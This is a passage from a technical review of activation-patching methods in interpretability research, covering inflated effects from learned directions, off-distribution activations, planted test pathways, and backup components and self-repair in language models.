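They also find the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a null result. They point out that a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a 50% reduction of its lead. This is a fair warning about the metric, but the average lead in this experiment was much larger, at about 3.5 logits. Reducing it by 46.7% would take the odds from about 33 to 1 to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that three components of this strength would be enough to change the answer.

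Their objection to a second experiment, on factual recall, is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction in that experiment on the same single pair of facts. Many directions could turn one given answer into another, even if none of them reflects how the model recalls facts.

The two teams nearly agree about the MLP. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, reached an interchange accuracy of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. The teams disagree about what to call an effect that an intervention can produce but ordinary inputs do not. Makelov and colleagues call it an error of interpretation, while Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as a discovery about latent structure in the network.

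It is also possible that the MLP contains two subspaces that both carry name position and cancel each other out, in which case patching one of them may reveal something real. Makelov and colleagues do not claim to have ruled this out, but they think it is unlikely, partly because the effect still appears with random weights and partly because near-perfect cancellation should be rare.

### How a part can exceed the whole

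In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the size of every learned direction's effect with that of whole-state patching at the same site, which requires no training. They measure effects in units of the total effect *T*, the change in the logit difference when the experimenter replaces the entire prompt. Whole-state patching gives exactly *T* at the readout, their term for the last layer's output at the final position.

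Let Δ = *g* − *h* be the difference between the donor's state and the receiver's, and let *w* be the gradient, which gives the change in the logit difference per unit of movement in each direction. If the later layers respond roughly linearly, patching along *d* has the effect

effect(*d*) ≈ (*w* · *d*)(*d* · Δ)

Take a full set of directions at right angles to one another, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ. Adding up their effects gives

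Σ (*w* · *d*ₖ)(*d*ₖ · Δ) = *w* · Δ

which is the effect of patching the whole state. The parts add up to the whole, whichever method chose them. If one direction scores 3*T* at a site where the whole state scores *T*, the remaining directions must contribute about −2*T* between them.

The three-unit network is linear, so the separate effects add up exactly to the total effect. The illusory direction adds 4 to the output. The perpendicular direction in the same plane, along which *h*₂ falls as *h*₁ rises, subtracts 4, and *h*₃ adds 4, for a total of 4. Patching the three units individually instead gives effects of 0, 0 and 4. The negative contribution appears only when the experimenter splits the state along diagonal directions, so a negative remainder does not show that the network contains a mechanism opposing the feature.

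For a single pair of prompts with a positive whole-state effect, the largest effect any one direction can have is

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between *w* and Δ. The best direction lies halfway between the two. In the three-unit network the angle is about 72 degrees and the ratio about 2.08. An objective that rewarded ever larger outputs would find this direction and push the output to about 9.3, although the donor input itself gives only 5.

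The angle is usually large in real models. In tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the readout, for which the formula gives a ratio of about 3.3. Most of the difference between two prompts' states is therefore irrelevant to the choice between the answers, and a learned direction can use that irrelevant variation to move the state further along the relevant direction than patching in the donor's whole state does. The angle, calculated from the training pairs alone, predicted the largest effect they could find with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model.

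### The objective chooses the size

Whether a method learns to exceed the donor prompt's effect depends on its training objective. Suppose the donor prompt gives "Rome" a logit 3 higher than "Paris", which is a probability of 95% if those are the only two answers. Cross-entropy improves further if the patch raises the difference to 6, or 99.8%, so training does not stop at the donor prompt's own effect.

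Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They trained DAS from the same starting directions with different objectives. At the readout, training with cross-entropy gave a median effect of 1.64*T* to 3.00*T*, depending on the model, and the effect exceeded *T* in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. When they used a squared error that penalised any departure from each pair's total effect, the median difference from *T* was 3.0%.

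On the indirect object task with two names, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded *T* on held-out templates in all 13 models tested. Every pair shares the geometry that allows this excess, so a direction that depends on it generalises. However, the excess often disappeared when the test sentences had a different construction.

The tests covered 18,221 internal sites that the change of prompt reaches, across six small models. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. A squared-error loss with *T* as its target also produced too large an effect, because one site usually carries only part of the total. The same loss produced an effect close to that of whole-state patching when its target was the site's own whole-state effect.

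That last result is partly expected, because a direction trained to match a given effect size will tend to match it. It shows that the objective controls the size of the effect, but not that the direction represents the feature. A comparison without DAS is more informative. Outside the indirect object task, patching along the difference between the two classes' mean activations produced 0.88 times the whole-state effect, summed over sites, and patching along the gradient produced 0.93 times. Patching along the untrained direction halfway between them produced 2.11 times the effect. The excess comes from the choice of direction, and training toward a larger effect is one way to choose such a direction.

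### A benchmark ranking reconsidered

This changes the meaning of some published rankings. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) compared seven ways of finding a direction on 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, the model has to continue "The author near the senators" with "is" and "The authors near the senators" with "are". The score is the change in log odds from patching, taken at the best position in each layer and averaged over layers. DAS scored highest in every model. In the largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, it scored 9.95, and the second-best method, a linear probe, scored 3.42.

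Arora and colleagues suspected that much of DAS's lead came from training it on the model's outputs. As a control, they replaced the target answers with arbitrary words, "dog" and "give", and subtracted each method's score on this task from its score on the real one. After this subtraction, DAS's score fell to 2.48, below the probe's 3.79. DAS also found effects in an untrained model.

The arbitrary-word control shows that DAS can force an output, but it does not show how much of the effect of DAS at a particular site the model would produce anyway. The benchmark also scored whole-state patching as a baseline. Tanyel and Ayvaz divided the published scores by the baseline score and found that the median ratio for DAS ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 across the nine model sizes. DAS exceeded the baseline in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size. The other six methods, which do not train on the effect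 of the patch, exceeded it in 112 of 1,740 cases.

They also found that the released code swaps the token positions of the two prompts, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected the swap and reran the five smallest models, the probes and the difference of means improved to nearly match whole-state patching. DAS still outperformed whole-state patching on all 19 tasks.

Scoring by accuracy makes it harder to see when a learned subspace has a larger effect than the whole activation. If patching the whole activation already produces the wanted answer for every pair, patching a direction with three times the effect also scores 100%.

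### What to report with a learned effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for any learned direction:

1. Measure the whole-state effect at the same site, with a confidence interval. A site may matter only in combination with another, so they also patch it together with one other region of the same layer and count what it adds. They use whichever figure is larger on the training pairs.
2. Divide the learned effect by the whole-state effect. If the interval for the ratio lies above 1, attribute the excess to the direction the objective chose, and do not count it as stronger evidence about the site.
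3. If the whole-state effect is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, do not conclude that the network uses the site.

In each case they also repeat the learned patch with all later attention patterns frozen at their values from the unpatched run. This shows whether the patch works by changing where later heads attend. The whole procedure takes at most five patched runs per pair.

They illustrate it with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The main prompt is "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is", and the donor is a negative review. The last row uses a different prompt, about a doctor, which ends in "I felt very". All effects are multiples of *T*:

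| Site | Whole state | Learned direction | Ratio | Learned direction, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.44 |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.10 | 0.86 | 8.5 | 0.09 |
| Readout | 1 | 2.98 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| "I", layer 16 | About 0 | 0.048 | – | 0.006 |
| "very", layer 12 | About 0 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |

At "cherished", the learned direction mostly works by making later heads attend more to that word. By layer 10 the model makes little further use of the word, and whole-state patching has little effect, but a map of DAS effects alone would show it as one of the most important sites in the sentence. At the readout there is no later attention to change, so the excess over whole-state patching comes entirely from the geometry.

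Across the six small models, 4,300 sites had a significant learned effect but no significant positive whole-state effect. Most of these learned effects were small, with a median of 0.04*T*.

The interval around a recovery ratio matters as much as the ratio itself. An earlier study reported a sentiment direction that recovered 109.8% of the logit difference at a site where whole-state patching recovers exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the study's code and got 114.7%, with an interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Because that interval includes 100%, the published figure is not firm evidence that the direction outperforms whole-state patching.

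### Where the whole-state reference fails

A ratio near 1 does not show whether the direction is the right one. In the three-unit network, the illusory direction has exactly the same effect as the whole activation, so the example that started the debate passes the check. In GPT-2, the ratio correctly flags the MLP direction, which has an effect of 46.7% against −8% for the whole activation. But it also flags the residual direction (140.7% against 123.6%), which Makelov and colleagues had validated with several other tests. Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that their check measures only the size of an effect.

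Because a whole-state patch copies everything in the activation, it can also understate the effect of a single feature. Suppose a donor changes both the subject noun of a sentence and its number. The change of number adds 3 to the logit difference, and the change of noun subtracts 2. Whole-state patching then has an effect of 1, while a direction that perfectly isolates number has an effect of 3. The check would wrongly attribute the extra 2 to the training objective. Unlike in the three-unit example, the negative remainder is a real property of the network, but the ratio is the same as for an inflated direction.

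Matched prompts can distinguish the two explanations. Six of the CausalGym tasks change the noun along with its number, as in "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that changed only the number, and the median DAS effect at the readout was still 1.20*T* to 2.14*T*, compared with 1.17*T* to 2.09*T* on the original pairs. Changing only the noun had an average effect of 0.00*T*. An opposing effect of the noun therefore cannot explain the excess in these tasks, but an experimenter with less closely matched prompts would have to repeat the test.

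In some experiments, patching the whole state is bound to do worse than patching a learned subspace. The RAVEL benchmark tests whether a patch can change one attribute of a city, such as its continent, without changing others, such as its language. Whole-state patching replaces all of them, so a learned direction that outperforms it may have done so by changing only the target attribute, as intended.

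Whole-state patching can also produce artefacts. In Pythia-410m, patching only the adjective and verb of a review at layer 14 had 120.3% of the effect of replacing the whole prompt. In the third landmark network from the beginning, the whole-state patch itself activated the dormant pathway, so a learned direction that activated it equally would have a ratio of 1.

The additive decomposition applies to orthogonal parts, so it may not hold for overlapping features. It also assumes a nearly linear response. This assumption works well at the readout of most models, but at 4,894 sites inside the network, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, mostly by changing attention. The comparison with whole-state patching does not depend on this approximation, because the experimenter measures both effects directly.

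Cancellation within a single feature is the hardest case, because matched prompts cannot separate two subspaces that carry the same feature but push the answer in opposite directions. If their effects are 2 and −2, the whole-state effect is 0, and under the third step we should not conclude that the network uses the site. Tanyel and Ayvaz reply that only the net effect reaches the output, and that it was close to zero at the sites they discuss. That is a good reason not to credit the site with the model's answer, but the two subspaces could still play a part in the computation. If they are separate mechanisms, some ordinary prompts should vary one without the other, and whole-state patching between those prompts would then have an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave open whether any input, as opposed to an intervention, can activate the routes that DAS finds.

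## Activations the model never produces by itself

Whole-state patching inserts an activation that the model produced on the donor prompt. Many other interventions insert an off-distribution activation, which is one outside the set that ordinary prompts produce at that site.

### How two natural activations make an unnatural one

Suppose a component has two units, and its natural activations fill a circle of radius *r*. The points (*r*, 0) and (0, *r*) both lie on the edge. An experimenter who takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gets (*r*, *r*), at a distance from the centre of

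√(*r*² + *r*²) ≈ 1.41*r*

If natural activations fill a circle, replacing one coordinate of an activation with that of another can produce a point well outside the circle, even though each coordinate is within its usual range. Grant and colleagues give this example and prove that, among convex regions (those without dents or holes), only a box with sides parallel to the axes contains every such mixture. In any other convex region, some pair of natural activations will produce an unnatural one.

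They looked for the same shift in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using DAS, mean-difference patching (adding the difference between two classes' average activations) and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned directions, and the experimenter inserts that approximation into the model.

Grant and colleagues compared the activations inserted by each method with natural ones using earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match the other. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations. They stress that this does not invalidate the methods.

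*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) confirms the shift for sparse autoencoders. (This is a different Luo from the one who tested steering vectors against shuffled labels.) The paper measures the shift with the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the distance between reconstructions and real activations was 1.99, compared with 0.22 between two samples of real activations.

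### Harmless and pernicious shifts

A shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. In the simplest case, the next layer multiplies the activation *h* by a matrix *W*, and the shift *v* satisfies *Wv* = 0. Then

*W*(*h* + *v*) = *Wh* + *Wv* = *Wh*

and everything downstream stays the same, however far *v* has moved the activation. Later layers can also ignore a shift because they respond only to part of what a number records. If they check only whether a coordinate is positive, replacing a 5 with a 1 changes nothing, even if a 1 never occurs in that context. Real models tolerate some shifts too. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) describes "activation plateaus", regions around natural activations where small disturbances have little effect downstream.

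A shift is pernicious if it switches on a dormant pathway that then influences the output. The contrived network that Grant and colleagues built, mentioned at the start as an example of a corruption artefact, shows both kinds. It takes four numbers and computes three hidden units:

*u*₁ = max(0, 0.75*h*₁ + 0.25*h*₂ + 0.5*h*₄ − 0.5)

*u*₂ = max(0, *h*₂ − 0.5)

*u*₃ = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄)

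The score is their sum, and a positive score means class A. The average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), which the experimenter adds to each class B input:

| Input | Activation | Hidden units | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, second | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, first | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, second | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
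| B, first, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both patches produce unnatural activations and flip the decision to A. The first works entirely through *u*₃, which no natural input activates. But the second gives the hidden units exactly the values they have on a natural class A input, so the rest of the computation is ordinary.

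Grant and colleagues suggest moving a suspect activation to the nearest point in the region spanned by natural class A activations. If the patch's effect then disappears, they attribute the effect to the unnatural part of the activation. Here the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both patches, and its score is 0, so the projection removes the effect of the harmless patch as well as the pernicious one. This point is the midpoint between two natural activations, but it is not natural in this network, and the network does not assign it to class A.

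A pernicious shift can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, to the network, with a score that depends on *u*₃ and on a signal from the context. On natural inputs, the network outputs C only if that signal is above 1.25. After the first patch, a signal of 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested the patch only with weak context signals would see the expected switch to A but miss that the patch had also made C more likely. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change and point out that no one can test every context.

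### Harm depends on the claim

Whether a patch is good evidence depends on the claim. The first patch in the table shows that adding the vector makes the network answer A, which is enough for someone who wants to control the network. It does not show that the network normally reaches A in that way.

A shift *v* with *Wv* = 0 is harmless to a claim about the layer's output, but not to every claim about the steps inside the layer. The individual products that are summed to give *Wv* may be large and cancel out, so an experimenter who studied one of them would see a change. A researcher may also make such a shift deliberately, to test whether later layers ignore it. Grant and colleagues conclude that no list of harmless shifts can hold for all claims.

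### Training patches to stay close

Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent unnatural activations by adding a penalty to DAS training. For each patched activation *ĥ*, they average natural activations that have the variable values the patch is supposed to produce. If a patch should change the number of a noun and keep its gender, for instance, the average covers natural cases with the new number and the old gender. With this average as the target *t*,

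penalty = ½|*ĥ* − *t*|² − ½ cos(*ĥ*, *t*)

and DAS minimises its usual loss plus the penalty times a chosen weight. In a 7-billion-parameter model, small weights brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering interchange accuracy.

They then used a version of the penalty in place of the usual loss on a small network with ten classes. The earth mover's distance along the two relevant features fell from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy stayed above 99%. Subspaces trained this way also transferred better to classes with different spacing. Across 30 trained subspaces, the distance accounted for 73% of the variation in transfer accuracy. But these subspaces came from three training objectives, so the objective may have affected the distance and the transfer separately.

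The penalty requires labels for every variable and natural examples of every combination. It also shrinks both harmless and pernicious shifts, and Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller shift can still activate a hidden pathway. The target is an average, so it can be unnatural too. In the three-unit network, averaging the two class A activations gives the same midpoint that the network does not classify as A.

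Luo and colleagues correct the activation after the intervention instead. They trained a diffusion model, the kind used to generate images, on 1 billion activations. They add noise to a steered activation, and the diffusion model removes it in 20 steps, which moves the activation back towards natural ones. This made the text more fluent at the same steering strength. That is useful for steering, but fluent text is not evidence that the model used its normal mechanism.

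### Planting pathways to get known answers

Liu and Chen inserted their dormant pathways into the pretrained models GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B to find out whether any test can detect a pernicious shift. They used an agreement task, in which the model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and a gender task, in which it continues "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

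Each planted unit reads the input *x* of an MLP a few layers after the patched site and computes

*a* = max(0, *u* · *x* − *b*)

where *u* is a chosen direction. Liu and Chen set the threshold *b* slightly above the highest value of *u* · *x* on any prompt in the benchmark. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model answers them as before. An intervention that pushes *x* past the threshold activates the unit, which then changes the logit difference by about 3 for each standard deviation of overshoot.

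They planted 24 units at a time, in four versions that differ in where the output goes:

- In the silent version, new units write directly to the output.
- In the hijacked version, they drive one existing neuron.
- In the distributed version, they drive 64 existing neurons.
- In the in-range version, they drive 128 neurons but never push any of them outside its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

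Liu and Chen ran 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations. These included whole-state patches, mean-difference patches of varying strength and several kinds of DAS. They repeated each intervention with the planted units switched off. If an intervention produced the intended answer only with the units on, they labelled it a wrong-mechanism success.

### Distance does not identify the wrong mechanism

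The obvious warning sign is an inserted activation far from any natural one. Liu and Chen measured this distance in several ways. For each measure, they calculated how often a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success was farther from natural activations than a randomly chosen genuine success. A perfect test would score 1 and guessing would score 0.5.

On the gender task, the distance to the nearest natural activation and the distance to a flat surface fitted through nearby natural activations (local PCA) both scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all models and kinds of pathway. The wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can change the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one.

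Reversing the rule to distrust the closest patches would turn a score of 0.21 into 0.79. But it would not help on the agreement task in the Pythia models, where these distances scored 0.47 to 0.62. The pattern also depends on how strong an effect Liu and Chen gave the planted units.

When failed interventions are included, local PCA distance is somewhat useful for identifying those in which the planted units supplied most of the decision, with scores of 0.53 to 0.84. It fails among successful interventions, which are the ones researchers usually draw conclusions from.

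Liu and Chen tested whether distance separates harmless from pernicious shifts in a small synthetic network. The distance measures flagged 93% to 100% of the harmless cases when thresholds were set to catch 90% of the pernicious ones. Grant and colleagues had proposed a better test. It adds only the unnatural part of a patched activation to other natural activations and checks whether the output changes. This test flagged 4% of the harmless cases in the synthetic network, but its scores in the language models ranged from 0.23 to 0.87.

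Researchers nevertheless use distance as evidence that their patches are valid. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, automates this check. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the shift in each direction by the natural spread in that direction, and flags a patch when the distance exceeds 2. It then labels a flagged patch harmless if its effect is below 10% of the original difference between the two answers, and pernicious otherwise.

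Both steps of this rule have problems. In Liu and Chen's experiments, Mahalanobis distance scored between 0.28 and 0.82 at identifying wrong-mechanism successes. The threshold also looks far too low for a long vector. If natural activations follow a normal distribution in *n* dimensions, their typical Mahalanobis distance is about √*n*. For the 4,096-dimensional activations in Nadaf's experiments, that is 64, so almost every natural activation would exceed the threshold unless the library rescales the distance. The second step treats a large effect as a bad sign, although a patch that transfers the right feature should also have one. Nadaf calls the check a partial mitigation.

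A distance check is more informative with a control site. Kumaran and colleagues compared patches at the line break, where they believed Gemma stores its confidence, with patches one token later. The activations moved about equally far from their clean values at both positions, but the effects on stated confidence differed markedly. General damage from unnatural activations therefore probably doesn't explain the difference. However, a dormant pathway that reads only from the line break would produce the same pattern.

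### Limiting later neurons to their natural range

Liu and Chen propose a test that ignores the patched activation itself and examines what it does downstream. They call the result the Hidden-Pathway Contribution, and calculate it in four steps:

1. Run the model on natural prompts and group them by answer. For every MLP neuron after the patched site, record the range of its values at the final token for each answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
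2. Run the intervention and note the answer and the logit difference.
3. Run the intervention again, but limit every one of those neurons to its range for that answer. If a neuron exceeds the upper limit, set it to the limit. Do this layer by layer, so that later layers receive the corrected values.
4. Measure how much of the logit difference has disappeared, and divide by the median size of the logit difference on natural prompts. If none has disappeared, the result is 0.

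The third landmark network from the beginning shows how this works. The patched run has a logit difference of 1.5 in favour of Paris, and the dormant unit supplies 4.5 of it. On natural prompts, the unit is always 0 and the logit difference has a size of 3. Limiting the unit to 0 brings the patched run to −3, so the contribution is

(1.5 − (−3)) / 3 = 1.5

The decision depended on unnatural activity whose effect was one and a half times the size of an ordinary decision. The network that favours Paris after any tower would score 0, because it uses a component that is also active on natural prompts.

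The table gives the range of scores across the four models and both tasks, again for telling wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones:

| Planted pathway | Local PCA distance | Limiting only usually inactive neurons | Limiting all neurons | Projecting, then limiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | 0.21–0.60 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.83–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| Hijacked | 0.26–0.59 | 0.54–0.77 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.85–0.95 |
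| Distributed | 0.23–0.62 | 0.51–0.73 | 0.82–0.96 | 0.82–0.94 |
| In-range | 0.20–0.54 | 0.48–0.58 | 0.39–0.94 | 0.48–0.90 |

Limiting all neurons scored 0.82 to 1.00 on the first three kinds of pathway. Liu and Chen regard these results as a sanity check, since these pathways show up in exactly the way the test detects. Limiting silent units to 0 is almost the same operation as switching them off to obtain the correct label.

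Measuring how unusual the downstream activity looks, without limiting it, scored lower on the same pathways, at 0.57 to 0.94. Unusual activity may not affect the decision, and removing it tests whether it does.

The scores are averages within configurations and are less stable than they appear. When Liu and Chen pooled all the GPT-2 interventions on the gender task, the scores for the three easier pathways fell to between 0.68 and 0.77. Rerunning one configuration on a different GPU changed its score from 0.86 to 0.76 and the number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

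### When every neuron stays in range

The in-range pathway is the hard case because no single neuron has an unusual activation, so limiting the neurons scored only 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

Another example from Grant and colleagues shows how this can happen. A layer computes

*y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ + ½*h*₃ + ½*h*₄

and the sign of *y* decides the answer. On natural inputs, *h*₁ and *h*₂ are always equal and cancel out, so the decision depends on *h*₃ and *h*₄. The receiving input is (1, 1, 1, 1), with *y* = 1, and the donor is (3, 3, −1, −1), with *y* = −1. Patching only *h*₂ gives (1, 3, 1, 1) and *y* = −1, exactly the donor's output. All four values occur on ordinary inputs, so checking them one at a time would reveal nothing. The patch works by upsetting a balance that the network always maintains. Grant and colleagues think that such exact cancellation is unlikely in practice.

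To catch unusual combinations, Liu and Chen first moved each layer's activation onto a surface fitted through its 30 nearest natural neighbours with the same answer, then limited the neurons. This raised the in-range scores to 0.73–0.85 in the Pythia models and 0.85 in Qwen on the agreement task. On the gender task, the scores reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen, where none of their tests was reliably better than guessing. They consider the problem open.

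### Training finds the planted pathways

The planted units also show how readily a trained intervention uses a shortcut. Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with silent, hijacked or distributed pathways. On the gender task, the planted units supplied more than half of the decision in 81% to 100% of successful DAS interventions. On the agreement task, they did so in at most 7% of successes in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen. Liu and Chen link the low rate in GPT-2 to the strong natural signal for agreement, which makes DAS less likely to use a shortcut.

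In GPT-2, they then penalised DAS for unnatural activity in later layers, whereas Grant and colleagues' penalty applies to the patched activation itself. On the gender task, the share of successes that relied mainly on the three easier pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%, so DAS had mostly found the model's own mechanism instead.

The penalty did not stop a restricted version of DAS from relying on the planted units. Liu and Chen excluded from the search the direction that ordinary DAS had found and the 32 directions along which activations at the site vary most. With little of the genuine signal left to find, the penalised search succeeded less often, but 92% to 100% of its remaining successes on the gender task still relied on the planted units.

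### How common the problem is

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how often such pathways occur in ordinary models. So Liu and Chen applied their test to unmodified models and measured the share of successes with a contribution above 1, meaning that unnatural activity contributed more than a typical natural decision does. For whole-state patching, mean-difference patching and ordinary DAS, this share was at most 0.8% in GPT-2, the Pythia models and Qwen.

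Restricted DAS was a more demanding test. In Pythia-6.9B, it still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task, when only the most variable direction and the ordinary DAS direction were excluded. None of its 2,232 successes exceeded the threshold. The likely explanation is that the genuine signal extends over more directions than the experimenters excluded.

Qwen was the exception. On the agreement task, 49 of 154 successes exceeded the threshold with one direction excluded in addition to the DAS direction, and 47 of 155 did with four excluded. That is about 30% of successes, but restricted DAS succeeded on only 6% of examples. All the suspicious cases came from patches at the final token and involved normally active neurons pushed outside their range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because no one knows the true mechanism, and because limiting neurons can exaggerate the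 contribution if later layers react to the change.

The low rates elsewhere are reassuring only about the kinds of pathway the test can detect, because a model with many in-range pathways would also have a low rate. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes through the three easier kinds, but at most 2.6% of those through in-range pathways.

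The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token, so it can miss pathways that run through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz found 4,300 sites in unmodified models with a learned effect but no clear positive whole-state effect. Freezing attention removed 75% of the learned effect summed over these sites.

Attention can amplify a modest change because the weight a head gives a token, before normalisation, grows exponentially with the token's score. If a token receives 1% of a head's attention, raising its score by ln(100) ≈ 4.6 brings it to about 50%. Whole-state patching leaves the score unchanged if the head reads nothing that differs between the two prompts. Patching along a learned direction can still raise the score, because the direction can combine that difference with something the head does read. This patch never changes the activation by more than the distance between the two natural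 activations, so the size of the change does not reveal the problem.

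## Backup components and interactions between sites

Even with well-matched prompts and natural activations, a patch measures a component's effect in only one state of the rest of the model. A component can look unimportant because another component performs the same function, or because it has an effect only in combination with a component that the patch left unchanged.

### Necessary or sufficient

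Corrupting one activation in a clean run (noising) tests whether that activation is necessary for the clean answer, while restoring its clean value in a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. Suppose A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. C outputs 1 either when both are 1 (AND) or when at least one is (OR):

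| Run | A | B | A AND B | A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Noising A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noising B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoising B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If components A and B feed an AND gate, noising either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, while denoising either one leaves it at 0. If they feed an OR gate, denoising either one raises the output from 0 to 1, while noising either one leaves it at 1. An experimenter who patches in only one direction will therefore miss both inputs of one kind of gate. Noising A and denoising B produce the same state, but the experimenter compares it with the clean run after noising and with the corrupted run after denoising.

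The order of the components also affects which ones patching finds. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising finds the embeddings of both words, the head, and the neuron. Denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean value already contains the result of the earlier steps.

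Automated searches for circuits mostly use noising. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), none of three search methods identified both inputs of an OR gate in a toy transformer. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) recommends combining noising with denoising. It also proves that the smallest circuit with the best faithfulness keeps only one input of each OR gate, so a search for small, faithful circuits will tend to discard backups.

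Using both noising and denoising can still miss inputs that matter. Suppose a component outputs 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1, and all three are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Noising one input leaves the other two at 1, so the output stays at 1. Denoising one input leaves the other two at 0, so the output stays at 0. All three inputs look irrelevant in both tests.

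### The gap between the two directions

The difference between the two effects is informative in itself. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call it the interaction between a component and the rest of the model:

interaction = (clean − noised) − (denoised − corrupted)

For either input in the table, this is 1 − 0 = 1 with AND and 0 − 1 = −1 with OR.

On 1,000 pairs of indirect object prompts, Name Mover 9.9 in GPT-2 small had a denoising effect of 2.575 logits but a noising effect of only 0.294. Its interaction, the noising effect minus the denoising effect, was therefore −2.281. It ranked first of the model's 144 attention heads by denoising and twelfth by noising. The Duplicate Token Heads had a clear noising effect and almost no denoising effect. The corrupted prompts contained three different names, so there was no repetition for these heads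 to signal.

A negative interaction does not show which component takes over. Four of the Backup Name Movers had a negative interaction, but three of those four had about the same effect whether or not the regular Name Movers were working.

The gap between noising and denoising also depends on the prompts. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.919 when the corrupted prompts only swapped the two names, compared with 0.509 when they used three new names. Closer matching therefore makes the two rankings agree more, but it can also hide part of the circuit. With swapped names, noising no longer placed any of the four Induction Heads, which help detect the repeated name, among the top 26 heads.

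### Two causes that are each enough

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation behind these experiments, which says that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock and also without Billy's, so by this test neither rock broke it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Similarly, noising one input of an OR gate when both are on leaves the output unchanged, so the test misses that input's causal role.

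In preemption, one cause produces an effect that a backup cause would otherwise have produced, as when Suzy's rock breaks a bottle a moment before Billy's would have. Backup heads are the usual example in language models. Mueller writes that ordinary ablation will find the main component but not the backup, which is true only if the backup compensates imperfectly. If it compensated perfectly, ablating the main component would not change the output, and ablation would miss both.

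Mueller recommends testing components in both directions even without a matched prompt, by removing an activation where it is strong and injecting it where it is weak. Mueller argues that missing even a few components matters because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, so the missing components would not be a random sample. It is less clear how often redundancy causes components to be missed. Mueller concedes that no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that the effects of several components usually add up, so each can still be detected.

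### Self-repair

There is much better evidence for compensation after a component has been removed, known as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it by comparing two quantities. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the right answer's logit, without passing through later components. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then

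−0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

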